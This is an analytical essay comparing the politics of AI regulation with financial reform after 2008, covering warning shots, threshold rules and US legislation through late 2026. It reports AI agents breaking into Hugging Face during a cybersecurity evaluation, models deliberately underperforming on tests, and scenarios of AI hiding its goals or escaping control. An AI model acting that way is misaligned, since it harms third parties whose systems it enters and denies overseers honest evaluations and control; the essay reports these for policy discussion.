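*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 post, turns these worries into a checklist. A warning shot would have to be vivid, sudden and unexpected, and happen early enough to be useful. It would have to lead people to blame AI and turn against further AI development, and somebody would need a policy ready. The post applies most of these tests to several possible disasters.

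A pandemic made with AI would easily be vivid enough to serve as a warning shot, but investigators might never prove that AI had helped. They have not settled where COVID-19 came from, and a careful attacker could spread the work over several accounts and models. Governments would also want AI's help in fighting the disease. Military uses of AI have arrived gradually, and armies tend to want more of them after seeing how well they work.

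A cyberattack on essential services does better on most of the tests. The attack that closed the Colonial Pipeline in 2021 damaged no equipment but led to petrol queues across the south-eastern United States. It made a much bigger impression on the public than a technically sophisticated attack that cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians in 2015. Disruption to daily life seems to matter more than physical damage. But if a foreign government carried out the attack, the public would probably be angry at that government rather than at the technology.

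The checklist is demanding, and the 2008 crisis would not have met all of it. The mortgage market had been deteriorating for well over a year before Lehman failed, and people disagreed about whom to blame. Since reform passed anyway, the tests are better read as factors that make a response more likely, rather than as strict requirements.

*Preparing for a warning shot* is more optimistic about warnings. It argues that early writers on AI risk expected no useful warning because they imagined a single system that would hide its intentions until it could win. Developers now replace their models every few months, so a model with unwanted goals might act before it was ready to avoid being replaced. Models are also very good at some tasks and poor at others, which makes failed attempts more plausible. The post recommends deciding in advance what different incidents would mean and how to respond,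 before panic and self-interest affect people's judgement.

Advance decisions of this kind would also put pressure on people who say they will support stronger rules later. The post quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said much more significant action would require "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger" and enough knowledge of the danger to write sensible rules. His position is reasonable, but it would mean more if he had said what evidence would be enough. Alan Greenspan could have remained confident in derivatives through almost anything short of the crash.

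### The danger of the wrong plan

A shock can also move governments to do something harmful. In September 2001, terrorists based mainly in Afghanistan attacked the United States. Eighteen months later, the United States invaded Iraq, which had no part in the attacks. Some US officials had wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein for years, and after the attacks the public was much more willing to listen to them. The weapons they cited as a reason for war turned out not to exist.

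Yudkowsky and Soares see some hope in this precedent. If one government could use a disaster to justify a largely unrelated war, another might use a minor AI accident to justify banning superintelligence, provided that officials who favoured a ban were already in place. But people with other aims could use a shock just as well. One that frightened Americans about China might lead to a faster AI race, much as the Soviet satellite Sputnik led them to spend more on rockets and science in the late 1950s.

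People who share fears about AI may still disagree about which response would be harmful. *We should prepare a playbook for the day after a warning* gives the example of strictly limiting the public release of AI systems while leaving companies free to keep training more powerful ones. One reader replied that such limits would reduce investment and so slow training too. Another feared that they would hide what companies were building. It would be better to settle this disagreement before a crisis than in the week after one.

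Roberta Romano makes a similar complaint about crisis laws in finance, although most of Dodd-Frank at least dealt with the right industry. The 1998 moratorium on new derivatives rules is a closer parallel to Iraq, because the people who had a draft ready wanted less regulation of the contracts that had just caused alarm.

Some critics of AI regulation also worry about improvised policy. In May 2026, the conservative Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* complained that the Trump administration was abandoning a light-touch plan only a couple of months after publishing it. People who want few rules therefore also have a reason to favour settling policy in calm conditions.

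### Acting before the disaster

Proposals from the "rules now" camp range from a complete halt to fairly ordinary regulation. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the development of more capable AI. The campaign group ControlAI proposes a regulator that would license frontier developers, the companies building the most advanced models. Graham Steele draws his argument from finance in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader ...* (2026), written for the Roosevelt Institute. He accepts that industry bodies could play a narrow part but insists on public oversight.

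Politicians might also have more reason to act early on AI than they had on finance. *Warning shots* argues that in most past disasters, politicians could wait because their own lives and power were not at stake. A superintelligent AI would threaten both. The post compares it to nuclear weapons, whose destructive potential governments recognised before anyone had detonated one.

The nuclear comparison is only partly encouraging. Governments recognised the danger early, but their first response was to build the weapons. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament but failed to agree on how to achieve it. They signed their first treaty limiting nuclear tests in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. Fear seems to make leaders act before a disaster, but they may act in the wrong way if each side fears the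 other more than the weapon.

A compromise is to pass rules now that take effect only when an AI system crosses a measured capability threshold, for example when tests show that it could help a novice make a biological weapon. People who doubt that AI will become so dangerous should expect such rules to impose little burden. The financial reforms after 2008 give this idea some support. Banks and governments accepted a 7% capital requirement partly because it would not fully apply until 2019.

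The same record shows how thresholds fail. Congress raised the threshold for stricter bank supervision in 2018, after years of complaints from banks. Companies can also game a measurement, as banks do with window-dressing, and researchers have found AI models that deliberately underperform in tests. An independent body would have to run the tests, and the law would have to make it hard for regulated companies to get the threshold changed.

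### How far AI resembles finance in 2008

Governments could repair much of the damage of 2008. They put new capital into banks, most people who had lost their jobs eventually found others, and regulators had years to write better rules. Many possible AI disasters would also be recoverable, including a long failure of payment systems. But Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity would already have lost by the time a hostile superintelligence appeared, so nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. Even if only a few per cent of possible AI crises were irreversible, a strategy that needed a large crisis would be much riskier than it was in finance.

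People may also disagree about whether AI was involved in an incident at all. After Lehman failed, they disagreed about which bankers or officials were responsible, but nobody doubted that it was a financial crisis. When a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, investigators could not immediately say whether the attackers had used AI. Private conversations with chatbots are also hard to study. Andrew Strait of Britain's AI Security Institute, quoted in *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026), recalled that governments needed whistleblowers and internal studies before they had enough evidence to act on social media.

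Some AI harms would be easier to identify. At the same event, the Oxford researcher Gill Whitehead noted that people have little tolerance for harm to children. That could produce strict rules quickly, though they would probably apply to chatbots for teenagers and not the most dangerous systems.

Financial regulators in 2008 already had large staffs, decades of experience and legal powers over most big banks. The Fed could restrict risky mortgages without asking Congress. AI oversight has much less of this. The European Union has a binding AI law, but the national AI safety institutes mostly depend on companies' cooperation. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* observes that no institution, public or private, has evaluated frontier models at scale.

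This makes AI today look more like finance before the 1930s, a comparison Gruver (2026) also draws in *FDR's lesson for AI regulation*. The difference doesn't refute the crisis argument, since Congress created federal deposit insurance in 1933 and the Securities and Exchange Commission in 1934, but it does suggest a slower response. The first of those laws came more than three years after the crash of 1929, while the Fed and the Basel Committee could start work within weeks of Lehman's failure.

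Drafted proposals are more plentiful. In June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal regulation. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) describes a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American securities firms write and enforce their own rules under government supervision. It would cover any developer with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ calculations, and the supervisor could also designate individual firms that had arranged their business to avoid the rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a plan for regulating frontier AI before harm occurs, and counted only five to ten American firms that build such systems. These proposals are the nearest AI equivalents to designating a systemically important bank, and governments could adopt them after a crisis.

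But the drafts are least complete in their most important parts. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's framework specified pre-emption, the overriding of state laws by federal law, far more fully than how to measure dangerous capabilities or who would assess them. If a crisis came soon, Congress could therefore block state rules more easily than it could set up working federal ones. A similar imbalance helped opponents of derivatives regulation in 1998.

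The analogy is probably weakest on speed. Dodd-Frank became law twenty-two months after Lehman failed. An AI law passed in December 2026 after the same delay would be responding to an incident from February 2025, when the most advanced models were several generations older. Basel III took the rest of the decade to phase in, and American regulators have still not finished its last part. In *A blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI reports early signs that AI is speeding up its own development, and expects this to create problems that existing institutions are not equipped to handle. Banks in 2010 were still recognisably the same kind of business as before the crisis, although financial products had also changed quickly in the years before 2008.

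An AI crisis might not have a clear starting point. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) predicts that people would lose control of an AI system gradually before they lost it suddenly. The financial crisis also built up slowly, but it included one week in September 2008 that nobody in government could ignore.

Rivalry between states is a larger obstacle for AI than it was for banking. American, British and Japanese officials worried about disadvantaging their own banks, but they all wanted a stable financial system and could check one another's compliance from published accounts. The United States and China each see advanced AI as a source of military power, and neither can easily inspect the other's models. The Straits Times' *How can we tackle AI’s financial risks?* (2026) describes a proposed AI hotline between the two governments as a small symbolic step. A shared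 disaster might bring them closer, as Chatham House hopes, but a disaster that hurt only one side could easily worsen the rivalry.

This is less of a problem for domestic rules. The United States can regulate companies within its territory without China's agreement, just as Congress did not need other countries' consent to pass Dodd-Frank. Companies will still argue that strict rules help China, much as banks argued that strict rules would help London, and the companies may sometimes be right.

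### Waiting, preparing and legislating

People who say that AI regulation needs a warning shot may be recommending different policies. One is to wait and trust an incident to change minds. Another is to prepare by drafting laws, training staff and finding allies, but leave the main restrictions until a crisis makes them possible. A third is to legislate now, including rules that take effect only once a later threshold is reached.

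Preparing and legislating overlap. *Radical Optionality* recommends avoiding heavy regulation in the short term while building the government's capacity to regulate well if the need becomes clear. Much of that capacity would require new laws, such as one obliging companies to share information. The emergency powers that Chatham House proposes would also require legislation.

Which policy the 2008 case supports depends on what one thinks the crisis was required for.

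| If a crisis was required for | How well the 2008 evidence supports this | What it suggests for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Any reform at all | Poorly; Congress, the states and supervisors all made narrower changes before the crash | Legislate now for modest measures, such as incident reporting and independent testing |
| Reform this strong | Fairly well, especially for the consumer bureau, derivatives rules and 7% capital requirement | Prepare the strictest measures for a crisis, but do not count on surviving one |
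| Reform by 2010 | Well for most of the package | Start legislating now, because a bill can take years, and have a faster emergency version ready |

None of the three readings supports waiting for a crisis without preparing for one. Even if nothing could have passed without the crash, the reformers of 2009 would still have needed proposals and people to promote them, and the best prepared did well. President Bush could sign the law on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac seventeen days after Hank Paulson asked for emergency powers because a bill was already well advanced. There was no bill to create a procedure for failing investment banks, and passing one took more than two years after the Bear Stearns rescue.

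The Fannie and Freddie bill also shows why a failed attempt to legislate can be useful. Its supporters were trying to pass a law, not prepare for a crisis, but in the process they settled most of the disputes that would otherwise have delayed it. A serious attempt to pass AI rules in 2027 could also settle disputes early, even if it failed.

One good reason to be careful about legislating early is that regulators may not yet know what to require, just as the Basel Committee could not properly test its measures of capital until banks had failed. This is a reason to start with rules that produce information, such as requiring access for outside testers, before setting detailed technical standards. It is a weaker reason to delay limits on dangers that might be irreversible, because the evidence could come too late to use.

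A weak early measure can also reduce the pressure for a stronger one, as the derivatives dealers' voluntary framework did in 1995. An AI law that mostly wrote companies' existing promises into statute could have the same effect, particularly if it stopped states from going further. That risk is smaller if the early law lets states go further and gives a public regulator the power to tighten the rules without a new act of Congress.

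## How lawmakers have responded to AI incidents so far

The European Union, California and New York all passed AI laws before any incident that most people would call a warning shot. Since July 2026, American lawmakers have had a serious incident to respond to. AI therefore provides some further evidence on whether regulation needs a crisis, though the evidence on how lawmakers respond to incidents covers only a few months.

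### Laws passed without a disaster

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021. The act bans a few uses of AI, such as scoring people on their social behaviour, and sets requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants. Negotiators later added rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. The strictest of these rules apply to models that pose "systemic" risks. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses such risks.

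California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, cover only the most advanced models. They mostly require the largest developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and to follow them.

| Law | Main duties for developers of the most advanced models | What lawmakers dropped or softened | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Test for systemic risks and reduce them; report serious incidents | Stricter duties for all large general-purpose models, which France, Germany and Italy opposed | Duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 |
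| SB 53, 2025 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents to the state, usually within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | Independent audits | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, 2025 | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | A ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm; fines of up to $30 million, cut to $3 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |

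SB 53 was California's second attempt. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice, and SB 53 drew on their report. Roberta Romano wants legislators in finance to work in this order, with study before legislation. In California, that process produced a law fairly quickly, but the law was much weaker than SB 1047.

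The two state laws fit the pattern in finance, where legislatures passed narrow measures in calm times but rarely strict ones. Neither law lets the state stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. The EU AI Act is harder to reconcile with the view that reform needs a crisis, because it is a broad law with large fines, and the European Parliament approved it by 523 votes to 46.

Olson's logic may explain part of the difference. Most of the leading developers are American, so the firms with the most to lose had fewer allies among European governments than the big banks had in Congress. France, home to the promising developer Mistral, was among the governments that resisted strict rules for general-purpose models. In November 2025, before most of the act's high-risk rules had taken effect, the Commission proposed postponing them by up to sixteen months.

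ChatGPT doesn't meet the definition of a focusing event for any of the three laws because it was a popular product, not a disaster, although politicians and the public discovered it at about the same time. OpenAI released it in November 2022, nineteen months after the Commission's proposal, and EU governments had begun discussing rules for general-purpose models earlier that year. ChatGPT probably made those rules stricter and more prominent, but the EU would very likely have passed an AI law without it.

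ChatGPT probably did more than AI incidents to prompt the American laws. It is hard to imagine state legislators taking up catastrophic risks from AI in 2024 if hardly any of their voters had used a capable model. A new product can therefore put a subject on the legislative agenda without hurting anyone, which rarely happens in bank regulation.

### The break-in and the first bills

The federal government was already changing its approach before the main incident of 2026. In early June, President Trump signed an order asking AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release, as Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*.

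In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI called this a "warning shot".

The first bill came quickly, on 23 July, when two House members, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, unveiled a "kill switch" proposal that would let the government shut down or restrict models it considered too dangerous (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). But in early September Sabin (2026), in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, still described Washington as slow to respond. That week American officials were urging other G20 governments to take a hands-off approach to AI.

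By mid-September, Congress had several proposals to choose from. *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describe the main ones.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Kill-switch bill | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Require an off switch in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns |
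| Stop Rogue AI Act | Josh Gottheimer (D), Mike Lawler (R) | Have a federal agency write security standards for AI agents, voluntary for most organisations |
| FRONTIER Act, first version | Jay Obernolte (R), Lori Trahan (D) | Make large developers publish safety frameworks, and override state laws on AI development for three years |
| Federal testing programme | Josh Hawley (R), Richard Blumenthal (D) | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI for risks such as loss of control |
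| Senate draft, unpublished | John Thune (R), Ted Cruz (R), Amy Klobuchar (D) | Require developers to guard against catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws |

Republican Senator John Kennedy was about to introduce another kill-switch bill, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). None of the bills had a date for a vote.

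AI reformers were better prepared than Brooksley Born, who had only a list of questions when Long-Term Capital Management nearly failed. But they had many competing drafts and no agreement on which to support. The drafts differed on basic matters, such as whether the government would test AI models itself and whether a federal law should replace stricter state laws.

### Nineteen days in the Senate

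The draft by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had the best prospects, because Thune was the Senate majority leader and Cruz chaired the committee responsible. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* on 10 September that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. People involved in the talks saw it as the only realistic chance of an AI safety law before the November elections.

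The same people said their main motive was a researcher's resignation, not the break-in, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. The researcher, Jacob Coxon, had just left Anthropic, warning that the race to build self-improving AI could lead to human extinction. Other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke out around the same time.

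Coxon's resignation makes it harder to treat the break-in as the cause of what Congress did. The break-in was sudden and unusual, and it revealed a possible future harm. The resignation did no damage and revealed no new incident, yet it apparently moved senators more than the break-in had in the previous two months. Politicians and reporters may find it easier to understand an insider giving up a job than a technical report about software agents.

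The claim about motives comes from unnamed people, though, and it can't be the full explanation. The talks built on a bill that Thune and Klobuchar had worked on in the previous Congress, and Cruz had scheduled a committee session on AI before the August recess, then cancelled it to focus on child safety. Other legislators did cite the break-in. In a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that attacks by "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed lingering doubts about the danger.

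The warning about losing control of AI and OpenAI's loss of control over some agents probably reinforced each other. Senators might have paid less attention to the warning if the incident had not just happened. The Goldman Sachs bonuses of 2009 helped the Volcker Rule pass in a similar way, by renewing anger over the earlier bank rescue.

Momentum in the Senate did not last. On 11 September, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported a dispute over how far the bill should go. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, opposed a light-touch approach and did not want weak federal rules to override state laws.

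The Republican leaders outside the talks showed little interest. Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could "self-police", and signalled that the House would do nothing before a six-week recess that ran past the election. On 15 September Thune himself was unsure whether his bill would gain support. The next day Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, described the window for acting before the election as "essentially shut".

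The bill was gaining momentum on 10 September. By 29 September the talks were at a standstill, as Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Cruz said he was frustrated that the two parties had not agreed on a text, and he said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

Lobbying explains less of this than it would in banking. OpenAI was urging members of Congress to "act now" and pass mandatory safety requirements. Companies' preferences about what the law should contain may still have made agreement harder, but the most obvious obstacles were a president and a Speaker who opposed the idea, disagreement over state laws, and an election a few weeks away. In the summer of 2008, the election calendar also delayed Hank Paulson's request for a way to close failing investment banks.

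### The accord, the blocked bill and the hearing

On the day the talks stalled, Trump signed a voluntary accord at the White House with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). An executive order signed the same day replaced the government's term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

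Also on 29 September, the Democratic senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. Cruz objected, which was enough to block it, as Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. A single objection is little evidence of how many senators would have voted for the bill. But this procedure works only for bills that no senator minds enough to object to, and the Senate did pass two of Warner's other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency.

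The next day a Senate subcommittee chaired by Hawley held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined an invitation to testify. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, told senators: "These are our warning shots." Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, describes two disagreements that a law would have to settle:

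- **Liability.** Hawley wanted developers to pay for any damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, thought existing laws might already cover some cases, but urged Congress to consider strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault, when AI agents injure people or damage critical infrastructure.
- **China.** The Republican Joni Ernst and the Democrat Gary Peters worried that China would not slow down if the United States did. Another Democrat, Ruben Gallego, doubted that a government which restricts the internet so heavily would let AI agents run out of control.

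Andy Kim, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, raised the more basic problem that companies may never report many incidents. Lehman's failure was public immediately, but lawmakers may not hear about an AI incident unless the developer or the victim discloses it.

The accord has become somewhat more concrete since September. In early October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). On 3 December the White House published the first deadlines. By the end of December each company is to hire an outside auditor, form an internal team to monitor safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January it should have minimum standards for those controls, and aim to have a board committee review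 its compliance.

These deadlines are stricter than anything Congress has imposed, and they came five months after the break-in. But as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the promises are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The derivatives dealers' voluntary framework of 1995 is a discouraging precedent.

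### Responses that needed no new federal law

While the Senate was still debating, Governor Newsom of California announced on 9 September that he had signed two more AI bills. SB 813 requires the state to designate independent organisations to assess new frontier models by 2028, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors by 2029. Neither bill includes the kill switch from SB 1047.

Legislators had introduced both bills in early 2025, well before the break-in, so the bills were ready when public concern rose in the summer of 2026, much as the Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bill was ready in July 2008. It isn't clear that they needed that concern to pass, though, because California had already passed SB 53 in a year without a comparable incident.

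Other officials used existing laws. In mid-October the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The investigation had begun that summer. The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives too.

On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). A private group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, had already sued the company in September under the state's computer-access law. Instead of money, the group wanted a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's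 systems. OpenAI called that suit "completely without merit".

Financial regulators also found it easier to use existing powers than to get new ones, as the Fed did with its 2008 mortgage rules. The FTC and California may still change how AI companies behave, because a large penalty or a court order would bind OpenAI in a way the accord does not. But they can mostly act only after harm or deception has happened, and none of these actions gives anyone the power to approve a model before release.

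### After the November elections

The elections of 3 November changed the prospects for a federal law much more than anything Congress had done since July. Democrats won the House and the Senate, Bracy reports in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*, and will take control in January 2027. They plan to introduce many bills on AI and data centres, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). The outgoing Republican Congress had declined to pass restrictions on AI.

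Observers disagree about how much AI affected the result. In *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can’t Repeat Congress’s Tech Governance Failures*, Haven (2026) argues that voters deliberately chose candidates who promised to control AI. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) thinks AI decided few votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. Hashim's view seems more likely. Voters passed more than thirty local measures to restrict data centres, but they had plenty of other reasons to punish the president's party. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC published a month before the vote, only 17% of adults approved of Trump's handling of the cost of living.

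If so, this differs from 2008, when the crisis helped the party that favoured reform. The 2026 election was largely a separate event that happened to bring in a Congress more willing to regulate AI. Peter Conti-Brown expects financial laws to come about this way, with an election rather than a disaster as the trigger.

In early December members of Congress published the first three bills of the new period, which are stronger than those of September. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws.

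| Bill | Main sponsors | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) | Puts government testers inside AI companies and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (D) | Requires government approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan (D) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |

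The first version of Trahan's bill, in September, would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, and it had a Republican co-sponsor, Obernolte. The revised version drops the suspension, but Obernolte has not formally joined it. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer and the other two bills have none, so supporters may have gained stronger bills but lost votes they will need later.

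Supporters of a bill will need many Republican votes. On the morning after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might end up with as many as 56 senators and 261 House members. That would still leave them four votes short of ending a filibuster. Overriding a Trump veto would take 67 senators and 290 House members if everyone votes, so about eleven Republican senators and 29 Republican House members would have to join every Democrat. The reformers of 2010 needed only three Republican senators, and they had a president who wanted the law.

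Trump might still sign a bill. His administration already asks to see models before release, and Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act in effect formalises that approach. He would also find it easier to accept a law that gave the White House more control over AI companies than one that mostly empowered courts and states.

Another weakness of the SAFE AI Act is that most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. If Trump signed it in July 2027, they would apply from January 2029. The Commerce secretary would, however, get emergency powers to halt models almost immediately.

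Haven also warns that both parties have given in to the technology industry before, and expects companies to spend heavily on winning the Democrats back, which is close to what John Coffee would predict. Lawmakers' attention could also move elsewhere. In the first week of December, members of both parties were questioning Nvidia's chief executive about whether the company's chips had been diverted to China. That scandal may lead to stricter rules on chip exports, but it does little to advance proposals for testing AI models.

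### How this compares with 1998 and 2008

So far the break-in has had about as much effect on federal law as the two financial near misses had.

| Event | Direct harm | What Washington did in the next few months |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Capital Management, September 1998 | Heavy losses for the fund's investors | Held hearings, and blocked new derivatives rules for six months |
| Bear Stearns, March 2008 | Heavy losses for shareholders, none for creditors | Held hearings, but passed no law on failing investment banks |
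| Lehman Brothers, September 2008 | A global panic and a much deeper recession | Passed emergency rescues, but no lasting reform |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | A break-in at one company | Drafted bills, held a hearing and agreed a voluntary accord, but passed no AI safety law |

The closest match is probably the collapse of Bear Stearns. Both parties saw a problem then too, but left it to the next Congress. Both shocks did too little visible harm to make voters angry, so leaders who preferred to wait faced few political consequences.

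The aftermath of Long-Term Capital Management was worse for reformers, because Congress used it to stop new rules. Something similar could have happened in 2026. The September drafts would have overridden state laws, and a hurried compromise might have combined that override with weak federal standards. So when the talks collapsed, those who wanted strict rules may have lost less than it seemed.

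Small shocks often seem to lead to draft bills, hearings and investigations under existing law, but they seem much less likely to change the minds of a few powerful opponents. The evidence is thin, with only two American cases from finance and one from AI that isn't over. Northern Rock is evidence against this pattern, though the British government could rely on its own majority in Parliament.

It is also far too early to say that the July 2026 break-in failed as a warning. Dodd-Frank became law twenty-two months after Lehman's failure, and the same interval after the break-in ends in May 2028. December 2026 is about five months after the break-in. At the same point after Lehman's failure, in early February 2009, Congress had rescued the banks but had not written a reform bill, and the White House plan was still four months away. Judged by new regulation alone, the worst financial crisis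 since the 1930s would have seemed to have changed very little by then.

By that measure the AI bills are ahead of where the financial reforms were, although Congress in 2009 had an economic emergency to deal with first, and Obama had only just taken office. Later events may not show whether strict AI laws need a catastrophe to pass. If Congress passes one in 2027 without another incident, that would be good evidence that they don't, but the election would be a large part of the reason. If a much worse incident comes first, nobody will be able to tell whether the break-in would have been enough, just as nobody can tell whether the collapse of Bear Stearns would have led to reform without the worse crisis that followed.
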